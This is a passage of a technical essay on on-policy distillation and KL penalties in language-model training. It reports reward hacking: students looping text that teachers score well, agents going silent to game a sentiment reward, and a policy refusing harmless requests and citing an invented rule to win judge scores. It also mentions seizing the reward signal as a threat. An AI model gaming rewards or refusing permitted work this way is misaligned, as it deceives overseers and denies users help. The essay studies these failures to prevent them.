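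One response in the top group, to a question about a woman who walks to a coffee shop, was a few stray characters followed by "T 10" repeated more than 2,000 times. Another response in the group repeated the string ".slfwith" 2,155 times.

The test takes little compute because the teacher processes each response once and generates no text. However, the evidence for it is limited to one healthy ranking and to unhealthy rankings for three teachers with the same student. That student solved only 0.2% of the problems, so the test could provide little evidence about whether the teachers ranked correct answers higher. It could only show that they ranked long and repetitive answers higher.

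A designer can also add deliberately repetitive text to the sample, along with the usual trivial replies. If the teacher ranks any of these above ordinary attempts, the reward has a high floor, even if the student has not yet produced such text.

### Why repetition scores well

A teacher can rank repetition highly without ever writing it, because starting a loop and continuing one are different predictions. The teacher may give a very low probability to the first pointless repetition, but once a phrase has appeared fifty times, both models predict that it will appear again. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) for this effect, in which the teacher stays aligned with the student during a repetition loop and stops providing guidance.

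The average reward at any position can never exceed zero, and a loop gets very close to that limit. Suppose a student reasons for 1,000 tokens and earns an average of −0.2 per token, because the teacher would often have chosen differently. Another response reasons for 300 tokens at the same rate, then loops for 7,700 tokens at −0.001 each. Its average is

$$\frac{300 \times (-0.2) + 7{,}700 \times (-0.001)}{8{,}000} = -0.0085.$$

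Even if the token that starts the loop gets an extra penalty of 5, the average only falls to −0.0091, and the penalty affects the average less as the student repeats itself more.

This explains the ranking but only partly explains why training produces more loops. With a discount factor of zero, a token gets no credit for leading to easy agreement later. Training must therefore reinforce loops through the rewards of their own tokens, which could happen in at least two ways.

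The teacher may pick up a pattern faster than the student. If the student gives the next repetition a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward for repeating is log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47. Training then makes the student more likely to continue a loop early on, when it might still have stopped.

The training software may also subtract the average reward from each reward. Cui and colleagues mention that their training normalises rewards and advantages. If half the tokens in a batch earn −0.2 and the other half earn almost zero, subtracting the average of −0.1 turns these into −0.1 and +0.1. Training then rewards the tokens that earned almost zero and penalises ordinary reasoning. Cui and colleagues did not test either route separately.

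### Masking long responses and starting from a better student

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies on the failed pairing. One was a gate that masked every response that reached the length limit, removing it from the loss. Early in training, the gate made little difference because the student produced few such responses. As these responses accumulated, the original run collapsed, while the masked run recovered.

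The table gives average accuracy over four competitions, the three AIME ones and the easier AMC 2023. The untrained student averaged 1.44%.

| Teacher | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% |

With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, only about 10% of responses still contributed to the loss, yet accuracy rose by about three points. The gain with the 8-billion-parameter teacher was small, and accuracy fell on two of the four competitions. A mask based on length also misses loops that end early. The ".slfwith" response stopped after 6,465 tokens, so it would have stayed in the training data.

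The other remedy was a warm start, in which Cui and colleagues replaced the initial student with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. This student rarely wrote the repetitive text that the teacher favoured, never collapsed, and reached 16.38%. But it was already better at mathematics when distillation began, so part of its lead over the other students came from the fine-tuning.

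In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) report what distillation adds to a warm start in a different task. They trained student models to answer questions about a document from memory. Each student's teacher was the same model with the document in its prompt. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the answers match the correct ones on two sets of documents, QASPER (research papers on language processing) and BioASQ (biomedical articles).

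| Model and documents | Distillation only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, QASPER | 0.390 | 0.485 | 0.494 |
| Llama-3.1, BioASQ | 0.324 | 0.446 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3, QASPER | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3, BioASQ | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.407 |

The warm start improved distillation in all four cases. In one of them, though, distillation made the fine-tuned student worse, and comparing only the two distilled models would have hidden this. Anyone who uses a warm start should therefore report the fine-tuned student's score before distillation.

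Thinking Machines' successes fit the same pattern. Its main mathematics experiment began with a fine-tuned student. In another experiment, it skipped the fine-tuning but used a teacher that, much like JustRL, had been trained from the student's own base model with reinforcement learning.

### A falling loss in coding agents

The loss can also fall while an agent gets worse at longer tasks. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained student models to repair software by reading files, editing code and running tests. The method often worked. For example, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student improved from 35.9% to 39.4% on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark.

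The usual sampled-token reward and a top-K version, which compares the student and teacher over the student's most likely tokens, both worked for the Qwen student. But with the top-K version, a much larger student, GLM-4.5-Air, became severely repetitive while its loss continued to fall. With the sampled-token version and the same teacher, GLM-4.5-Air did not become repetitive, and its score on a multilingual benchmark rose from 41.6% to 45.0%.

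He and colleagues suggest that a flaw in the top-K formula contributed. For the student's $K$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p(v)$ from the student and $q(v)$ from the teacher, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} \frac{p(v)}{Z} \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $Z$ is the student's total probability for those tokens. The program treats $Z$ as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. The student can then lower the loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list, which the formula ignores. He and colleagues call this "support escape".

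Suppose the student and teacher agree exactly and give the listed tokens a total probability of 0.98, so the loss is zero. If the student then scales these probabilities down proportionally to a total of 0.90, each log-ratio becomes log(0.90/0.98) and the loss falls to −0.085. The training curve shows an improvement, but the student has moved away from the teacher, and the KL divergence over the full vocabulary has risen from zero to at least 0.084.

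This defect in the formula may not have caused the collapse, since the Qwen student improved with the same loss. He et al. note that GLM-4.5-Air more often chose tokens to which its teacher assigned very low probability, which would strengthen the push to move probability elsewhere. They did not retrain GLM with a corrected formula, which would directly test whether the defect caused the collapse.

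### Failed attempts and uncertain teachers

A student can get poor guidance even when it does not repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues describe "prefix failure", in which the student has made a mistake that it cannot recover from without going back. A good teacher then gives conflicting guidance, favoring both a consistent continuation of the text and a correction, for example with the word "Wait".

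Suppose the teacher favours "Wait" but the student writes the next step of its mistaken solution. The teacher then scores the position after that step, where it may favour "Wait" again, and so on after the next step. The student learns that it should stop, but it isn't shown the teacher's correction, because the teacher only scores text the student has written. Reverse KL also gives little weight to "Wait" if the student assigns it a low probability.

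Jiang and colleagues instead have the teacher rewrite the student's whole attempt, then train the student on the rewritten version. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same model as the teacher but giving it a reference solution. The trained student solved 9 of 23 hard problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts at each, nearly twice as many as the best method that left the student's text unchanged.

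If failed attempts provide poor guidance, training only on problems the student cannot solve should work badly. *Correcting or Continuing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five forms of on-policy distillation on such problems, using Qwen3 and Phi-4 models. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the KL divergence kept decreasing during training. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight results would go in the same direction with probability $2 \times 0.5^8 = 0.0078$. The same training process raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training set was not concentrated on problems the student failed.

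A teacher that is better on average can still push a student in the wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this with a choice among three responses. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the same idea.

| Response | Reward for the task | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
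|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.505 and the student's is 0.265. In text the student writes, the two disagree most over the mediocre response, so reverse KL makes that response less likely. In a small natural-gradient step, an idealised form of training update, most of the lost probability goes to the bad response because the student already writes it often. For every 0.01 that the mediocre response loses, the bad one gains about 0.009, the excellent one gains 0.001, and the student's average reward falls by 0.004.

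A student trained until it matched the teacher perfectly would reach 0.505. The early steps can still do harm, and a real student may never get that close.

The reward is also less stable when the teacher is uncertain. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* with a toy student that learns to choose among 80 options, five of which the teacher prefers. At each step, the student samples one of its ten most probable options and raises or lowers that option's score according to the usual log-ratio. The student's top choice changed 7.3 times on average during training when the teacher strongly preferred a few options, and 84 times when the teacher spread its probability more evenly.

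Some of this switching is harmless. The confident teacher gives its top option almost twice the probability of the next, but for the uncertain teacher the ratio is only about 1.2, so its student loses little by switching. The experiment also has no text, so it cannot show whether instability leads to repetition.

Jin and colleagues found a related effect in real models, where distillation made a student's predictions overconfident. The teacher's next-token predictions were substantially uncertain at 18.5% of the positions in its own text, while the distilled student's were that uncertain at only 6.8%. The researchers then added forward KL at positions where the teacher's predictions were uncertain. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student's chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts by about five points compared with ordinary distillation.

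### One answer to every question

Some of the models Cho and colleagues trained gave the same answer to many different questions. The worst model answered "yes" to 105 of 106 questions about its document. The researchers called a model degenerate if more than 30% of its answers were identical, and found 29 such models.

A model that always answers "yes" has a state-independent policy, as defined earlier for the packing robot, with the question as the state. Cho and colleagues trained two models on two sets of documents, and 25 of the 29 cases came from Llama-3.1 on QASPER, which suggests that this is not a typical failure of a similarity reward. For that combination, the table shows how many of each method's 20 models were degenerate.

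| Training method | Text used in training | Degenerate models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Teacher's | 0 |
| Forward KL | Teacher's | 2 |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | Student's | 3 |
| MiniLLM, also with reverse KL | Mixed | 4 |
| Adaptive-Policy Distillation, chosen setting | Mixed | 0 |

Forward KL on the teacher's own text produced almost as many degenerate models as ordinary on-policy distillation, even though the student generates none of that text and so cannot make it easy. Cho and colleagues therefore blame this pairing of Llama-3.1 with QASPER more than any particular way of training. Their method also produced degenerate models with the same model and dataset at two other settings.

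The type of loss may still make some difference. The four remaining cases all came from methods based on reverse KL, but they also all involved the same biomedical article. With so few cases, either the loss or the article could be responsible.

A script that answers "yes" to every question would be a useful control. If it scores well, the questions encourage the failure; otherwise, the model must have reached that answer some other way.

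These models need a different remedy from the repetitive ones. A mask on long responses would not remove one-word answers, because they never reach the length limit. The designer would have to count how often the same answer appears across questions.

### Comparing the explanations for repetition

The ranking test is the best evidence that the teacher's scores were at fault in the Qwen3 collapse, because it revealed the preference for repetition before training amplified it. The masking experiment supports this, since it kept the same teacher, initial student and training problems and changed only which responses could affect the student.

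The paper that first reported that collapse attributed it to a large mismatch between teacher and student. This explanation fits the comparison with JustRL, whose student was a close relative, and the difference between the Qwen and GLM coding agents. It also fits the warm start, which moved the student closer to sensible solutions. However, the student recovered under masking despite the same initial mismatch, so mismatch alone did not make collapse inevitable.

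The two explanations can both be true. A weak student generates text that its teacher would never generate, and the teacher's scores on such text may be a poor guide to quality. A closer match would then help because the student would generate less of the text that the teacher scores unreliably.

Gradient errors are a weaker explanation for the Qwen3 case. Support escape requires a truncated list of tokens, which the sampled-token version used by Cui et al. does not have. He et al. also used that version, without any repetition. Both of Cui et al.'s runs used the approximation that ignores a token's effect on later rewards, and one succeeded.

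That approximation can still do harm in other cases. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which it leads to an average reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5. But restoring the future rewards could encourage loops. In the earlier example, the student's total penalty is 200 for 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but only about 68 if it reasons for 300 tokens and then loops. Stopping after 300 tokens brings a penalty of 60, so a student could also learn to give up early.

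A further experiment could test whether the collapse comes from the student's mismatch with its teacher or from a biased signal. The designer would fine-tune the weak Qwen3 student on its own non-repetitive responses, then distil it as before. The student would be no better at mathematics and hardly closer to its teacher, but it would start with far fewer loops. If it no longer collapsed, the loops in its early responses would be the main cause, but if it still did, the wider mismatch would be the more likely explanation.

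## Similarity as a penalty on another reward

When similarity is used only as a KL penalty on a task reward, the penalty is meant to outweigh what the agent gains from exploiting shortcuts in that reward. It can fail if the reference policy gives a shortcut even a small probability.

For a prompt or starting state $x$ and a complete response or episode $y$, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

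The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The agent cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the resulting odds between two outputs:

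$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a sensor over the box counts cartons, and the packing robot can raise the count by waving one carton back and forth. A shift of packing earns 0.5 and a shift of waving earns 1. The odds of waving under the reference policy are 1 to 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy raises them by a factor of $e^5$, to about 1 to 67. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, and the robot waves more often than it packs. If the reference policy gave waving a probability of exactly zero, the best policy would also give it zero for any $\beta$.

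Training programs for language models usually add the task reward at the end of a response and spread the penalty over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Instead of a penalty, a designer can set a limit on the agent's KL divergence from the reference. *ARES* (2025) shows that a penalty amounts to such a limit. An agent that behaves like the reference, except that it always does something the reference does with probability $p$, has a KL divergence of $-\ln p$. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something the reference does with a probability of 1 in 22,026, and a limit of 20 nats lowers that probability to 1 in 485 million.

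The formula also implies that two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, their share among accepted answers should stay the same for each question. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this on a small network that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and these made up about 13% of accepted answers before training. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, although it ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. Tripling the learning rate raised it to 60 percentage points above its starting level.

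The difference arises because all the problems share the network's parameters. When an answer earns the reward on one problem, training makes it more likely on the others too, and less likely when it fails to earn the reward. Giving the same answer to every problem is a state-independent policy, and if that answer always earns the reward, gradient training can favour it more than the formula predicts.

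### Why an imitator leaves room for standing still

The reference is usually a model trained to predict the trusted person, rather than the person themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make the penalty ineffective.

Training a predictor minimises the forward KL from the person to the model, which barely penalises the model for giving small probabilities to actions the person never takes. If a worker never throws cartons and the model gives throwing one a 1% chance, the forward KL is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copied the model exactly would sometimes throw cartons, so the KL from the agent to the worker would be infinite even though the KL from the agent to the model was zero.

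It makes sense for a good predictor to keep such probabilities above zero. Suppose its data show a worker packing brown cartons for a year. The worker may pack every carton, or may pack every carton until the first red one arrives and then stand still for good. Both hypotheses fit the record perfectly, so more brown cartons cannot change their relative weight. A predictor that favors simple hypotheses gives the second one less weight, but nothing in the record rules it out. If the clause about the red carton takes 10 extra bits and each bit halves the weight, the second hypothesis gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first.

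When a red carton arrives, an agent that gains from standing still can behave as the second hypothesis predicts. With only these two hypotheses, the total penalty is ln 1,025, or 6.9 nats, however long the agent stands there, because after the first idle step the predictor treats the second hypothesis as correct and predicts more idling.

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues generalises this. When an event happens for the first time, then for any utility function and any target below the best achievable value, some policy exceeds the target with bounded total KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. The bound, in bits, is the sum of three program lengths and a small constant. The programs compute the utility function, recognise the event, and produce a number that combines the target with the predictor's probability for the history so far. The bound does not depend on how long the agent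 keeps acting or on what the trusted person would have done.

The theorem assumes that the reference is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. No computer can run it exactly. The theorem measures value using the predictor's model of the world. It proves that a policy with a small penalty exists, but doesn't show that training will find it. The conclusion is worrying only if near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

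More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the clock reaching step one billion is a new event with a very short description. An agent can imitate the reference without penalty until that step and use all of its permitted divergence afterwards.

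### A teacher that stopped talking

To test whether a real model behaves like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive it sounded, and the agent received that rating, between 0 and 1, as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

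The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation and that set how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

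The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the reply tended to be empty too, and the rating model scored it as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges raised the total reward because they were short, so more of them fit in a conversation. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. A 256-token conversation then has room for six friendly exchanges, which total 5.4, or 32 empty ones, which total 16. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more empty turns.

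Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. Similarly, a teacher model predicts the next repetition when a distilled student is stuck in a loop. With a limit of 10 nats, the agents could not make the change in spacing or guarantee empty replies, but they still used almost all of the 10 nats to make empty replies more likely.

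GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of the two named teachers.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with nothing. If they are right, the agents' behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral's own.

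The experiment supports only part of the theory. As predicted, silence was simple and incurred only a small penalty for departing from the reference policy. But the experiment did not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them.

### Totals and averages

The researchers also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The 20-nat agents left a larger share of their turns empty, because a longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. This happened even though the average fell from 0.078 to 0.039 nats per token, which looks like a tighter constraint. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before.

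The packing robot shows how an average hides this. Earlier, a robot that always waited had a reverse KL of 1.40 nats per step from a reference with a little randomness, or 1,400 over 1,000 steps. That reference judged each state afresh. Now let the reference predict from the robot's own history, as a language model does. At the first step that calls for an action, it gives waiting a probability of 0.01. At the second such step it gives 0.1, at the third 0.5, and at the remaining 297 it gives 0.999. Ignoring the steps where waiting is normal anyway, the cost is

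$$4.61 + 2.30 + 0.69 + 297 \times 0.001 = 7.9 \text{ nats},$$

or 0.008 per step. A robot that packs every carton with a slightly different grip, at 0.05 nats per step, would total 50.

Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total penalty over an episode, because a fixed average per step lets the total grow with the episode's length. But the total still can't distinguish a robot that has stopped working from one that works differently from the reference policy, and in this case the idle one gets the lower total. A plot of the penalty at each step would show the difference, since a few large penalties followed by almost none indicate that the agent switched behaviour. The designer can also run a static policy and add up its log-ratios to measure the total penalty for doing nothing. If the limit on the total penalty is above that sum, the agent can still adopt the static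 policy.

### Later tests of the penalty

Researchers have since tried KL penalties on models newer than Mixtral. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from one judge model and evaluated it with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores rose while the stronger judge's fell. Varying the KL penalty weight between 0.001 and 0.1 made little difference. The result fits the argument about simple shortcuts but does not test it directly, because complicated text can also fool a judge.

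Liu and colleagues also did runs without a penalty, using judges that reasoned before scoring. One policy learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule and praise its own refusal. It beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. Refusing whatever the user asks is close to a static policy, and it got high scores from judges much stronger than the model that learned it.

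Other results favour the penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a penalty weight of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a KL constraint stayed stable, while rewarding entropy without a reference was fragile. The KL term grows as the agent drifts from the reference, so it pulls the agent back, which an entropy bonus does not do.

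A stronger penalty also limits useful exploration. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Its method suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, and it reached a higher peak true reward at moderate divergence.

The way training reaches the optimum also affects the result. Suppose a designer trains to the optimum, resets the reference to the resulting policy, and does this for $k$ rounds. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the final policy should equal that of a single round with weight $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the reward used in training was roughly the same, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets, which the formula cannot explain.

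### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the penalty. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns it. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every other hypothesis at least as likely. The resulting action probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

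Suppose the set contains both hypotheses about the red carton. One gives standing still a probability of zero and the other gives packing a probability of zero, so the imitator gives both actions a probability of zero and asks the worker. Once the worker packs the red carton, that refutes the idle hypothesis.

If $\alpha$ is small enough, the true description of the person stays in the set with high probability. When it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The divergence from the imitator is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the person would never take. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum of their cubed probabilities over all time is finite.

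Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a first step, but hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) later proposed making the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, it therefore has much to lose from untried schemes. It hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted value drops.

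### Penalising unfamiliar states

A robot waiting in the parking bay agrees perfectly with the reference's actions, so a KL penalty on actions costs it nothing. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the states that the agent visits as well. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence

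$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

If the reference never enters the parking bay, the parked robot's divergence is infinite. Chi-squared also penalises rare behaviour far more than KL does, because it uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,026 episodes, the KL divergence between the distributions of whole episodes is 10 and the chi-squared divergence is 22,025.

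The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the reference's own states and actions. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the agent's improvements over the reference on the two rewards, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

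With $\rho = 0.6$, an improvement of 1 on the training reward at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.33. At a divergence of 4, the bound is −1, so a true improvement is no longer guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give a general guarantee of this kind. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

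The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
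| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chat model writes a single response, so comparing visited states is equivalent to comparing actions, and the last row tests only the change from KL to chi-squared, which gives a small gain. The figures also use the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess. The penalty still depends on the reference. If an imitator gives some probability to standing still, which the worker would never do, chi-squared increases the penalty for standing still, but the penalty remains finite.

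### When good work costs more than a shortcut

Any limit on divergence also limits improvement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality caps the agent's gain over the reference at $\sqrt{b/2}$ for a budget of $b$ nats, so 0.02 nats allow a gain of at most 0.1. A larger budget helps only if good work requires less divergence than the shortcut. If the reference succeeds at a task 1% of the time, an agent needs a divergence of 4.6 nats to succeed every time. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, the agent needs 13.8 nats, while waving a carton under the sensor needs only about 9.2, so any budget that allows the good work also allows the waving.

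In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that Cohen and colleagues' plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another thought that people can judge results, such as a cure for malaria, even when reaching them takes steps well beyond those they would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance.

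*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that corrects the reward instead. The method trains an agent on the flawed reward, collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and the reference's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards the agent should not have received. On the first four tasks in the table, the final agents beat the reference and did at least as well as agents trained with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. In further tests, the method stayed competitive even with a randomly initialised reference, because the reference only has to provide a useful comparison. However, the method needs extra feedback, which the researchers simulated from the true reward. On glucose control, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse again.

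### References that are too certain

A learned reference can also leave too little room. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots whose reference was a network fitted to a few recordings. For each state, the network gives a mean action $\mu_0$ and a spread $\sigma_0$. Away from the recordings, the spread shrank almost to zero, although the network had no basis for its predictions there. If the agent's spread equals the reference's, the KL divergence is

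$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

If an agent's mean action differs from the reference policy's by 0.5, the penalty is 12.5 nats when $\sigma_0$ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01. The gradients grow by the same factor, so the penalty overwhelms the task reward and pulls the agent towards the reference policy's poor guesses in unfamiliar states.

A minimum spread did not solve the problem, because the reference has to become less certain away from the recordings. Rudner and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model with that property. To isolate the effect of the spread, they gave several references the same mean actions, which on their own opened a simulated door about 80% of the time. Trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time when the spread came from a neural network, and close to 100% when it came from the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process required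 more computation. On one walking task, with a reference that used 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

In an unfamiliar state, this remedy's Gaussian process lets the agent try almost anything, whereas the pessimistic imitator forbids whatever the trusted person might not do. Rudner and colleagues could be this permissive because they rewarded the agent only for opening the door. With a reward like the teacher's, the same freedom would reduce the penalty for silence even further.
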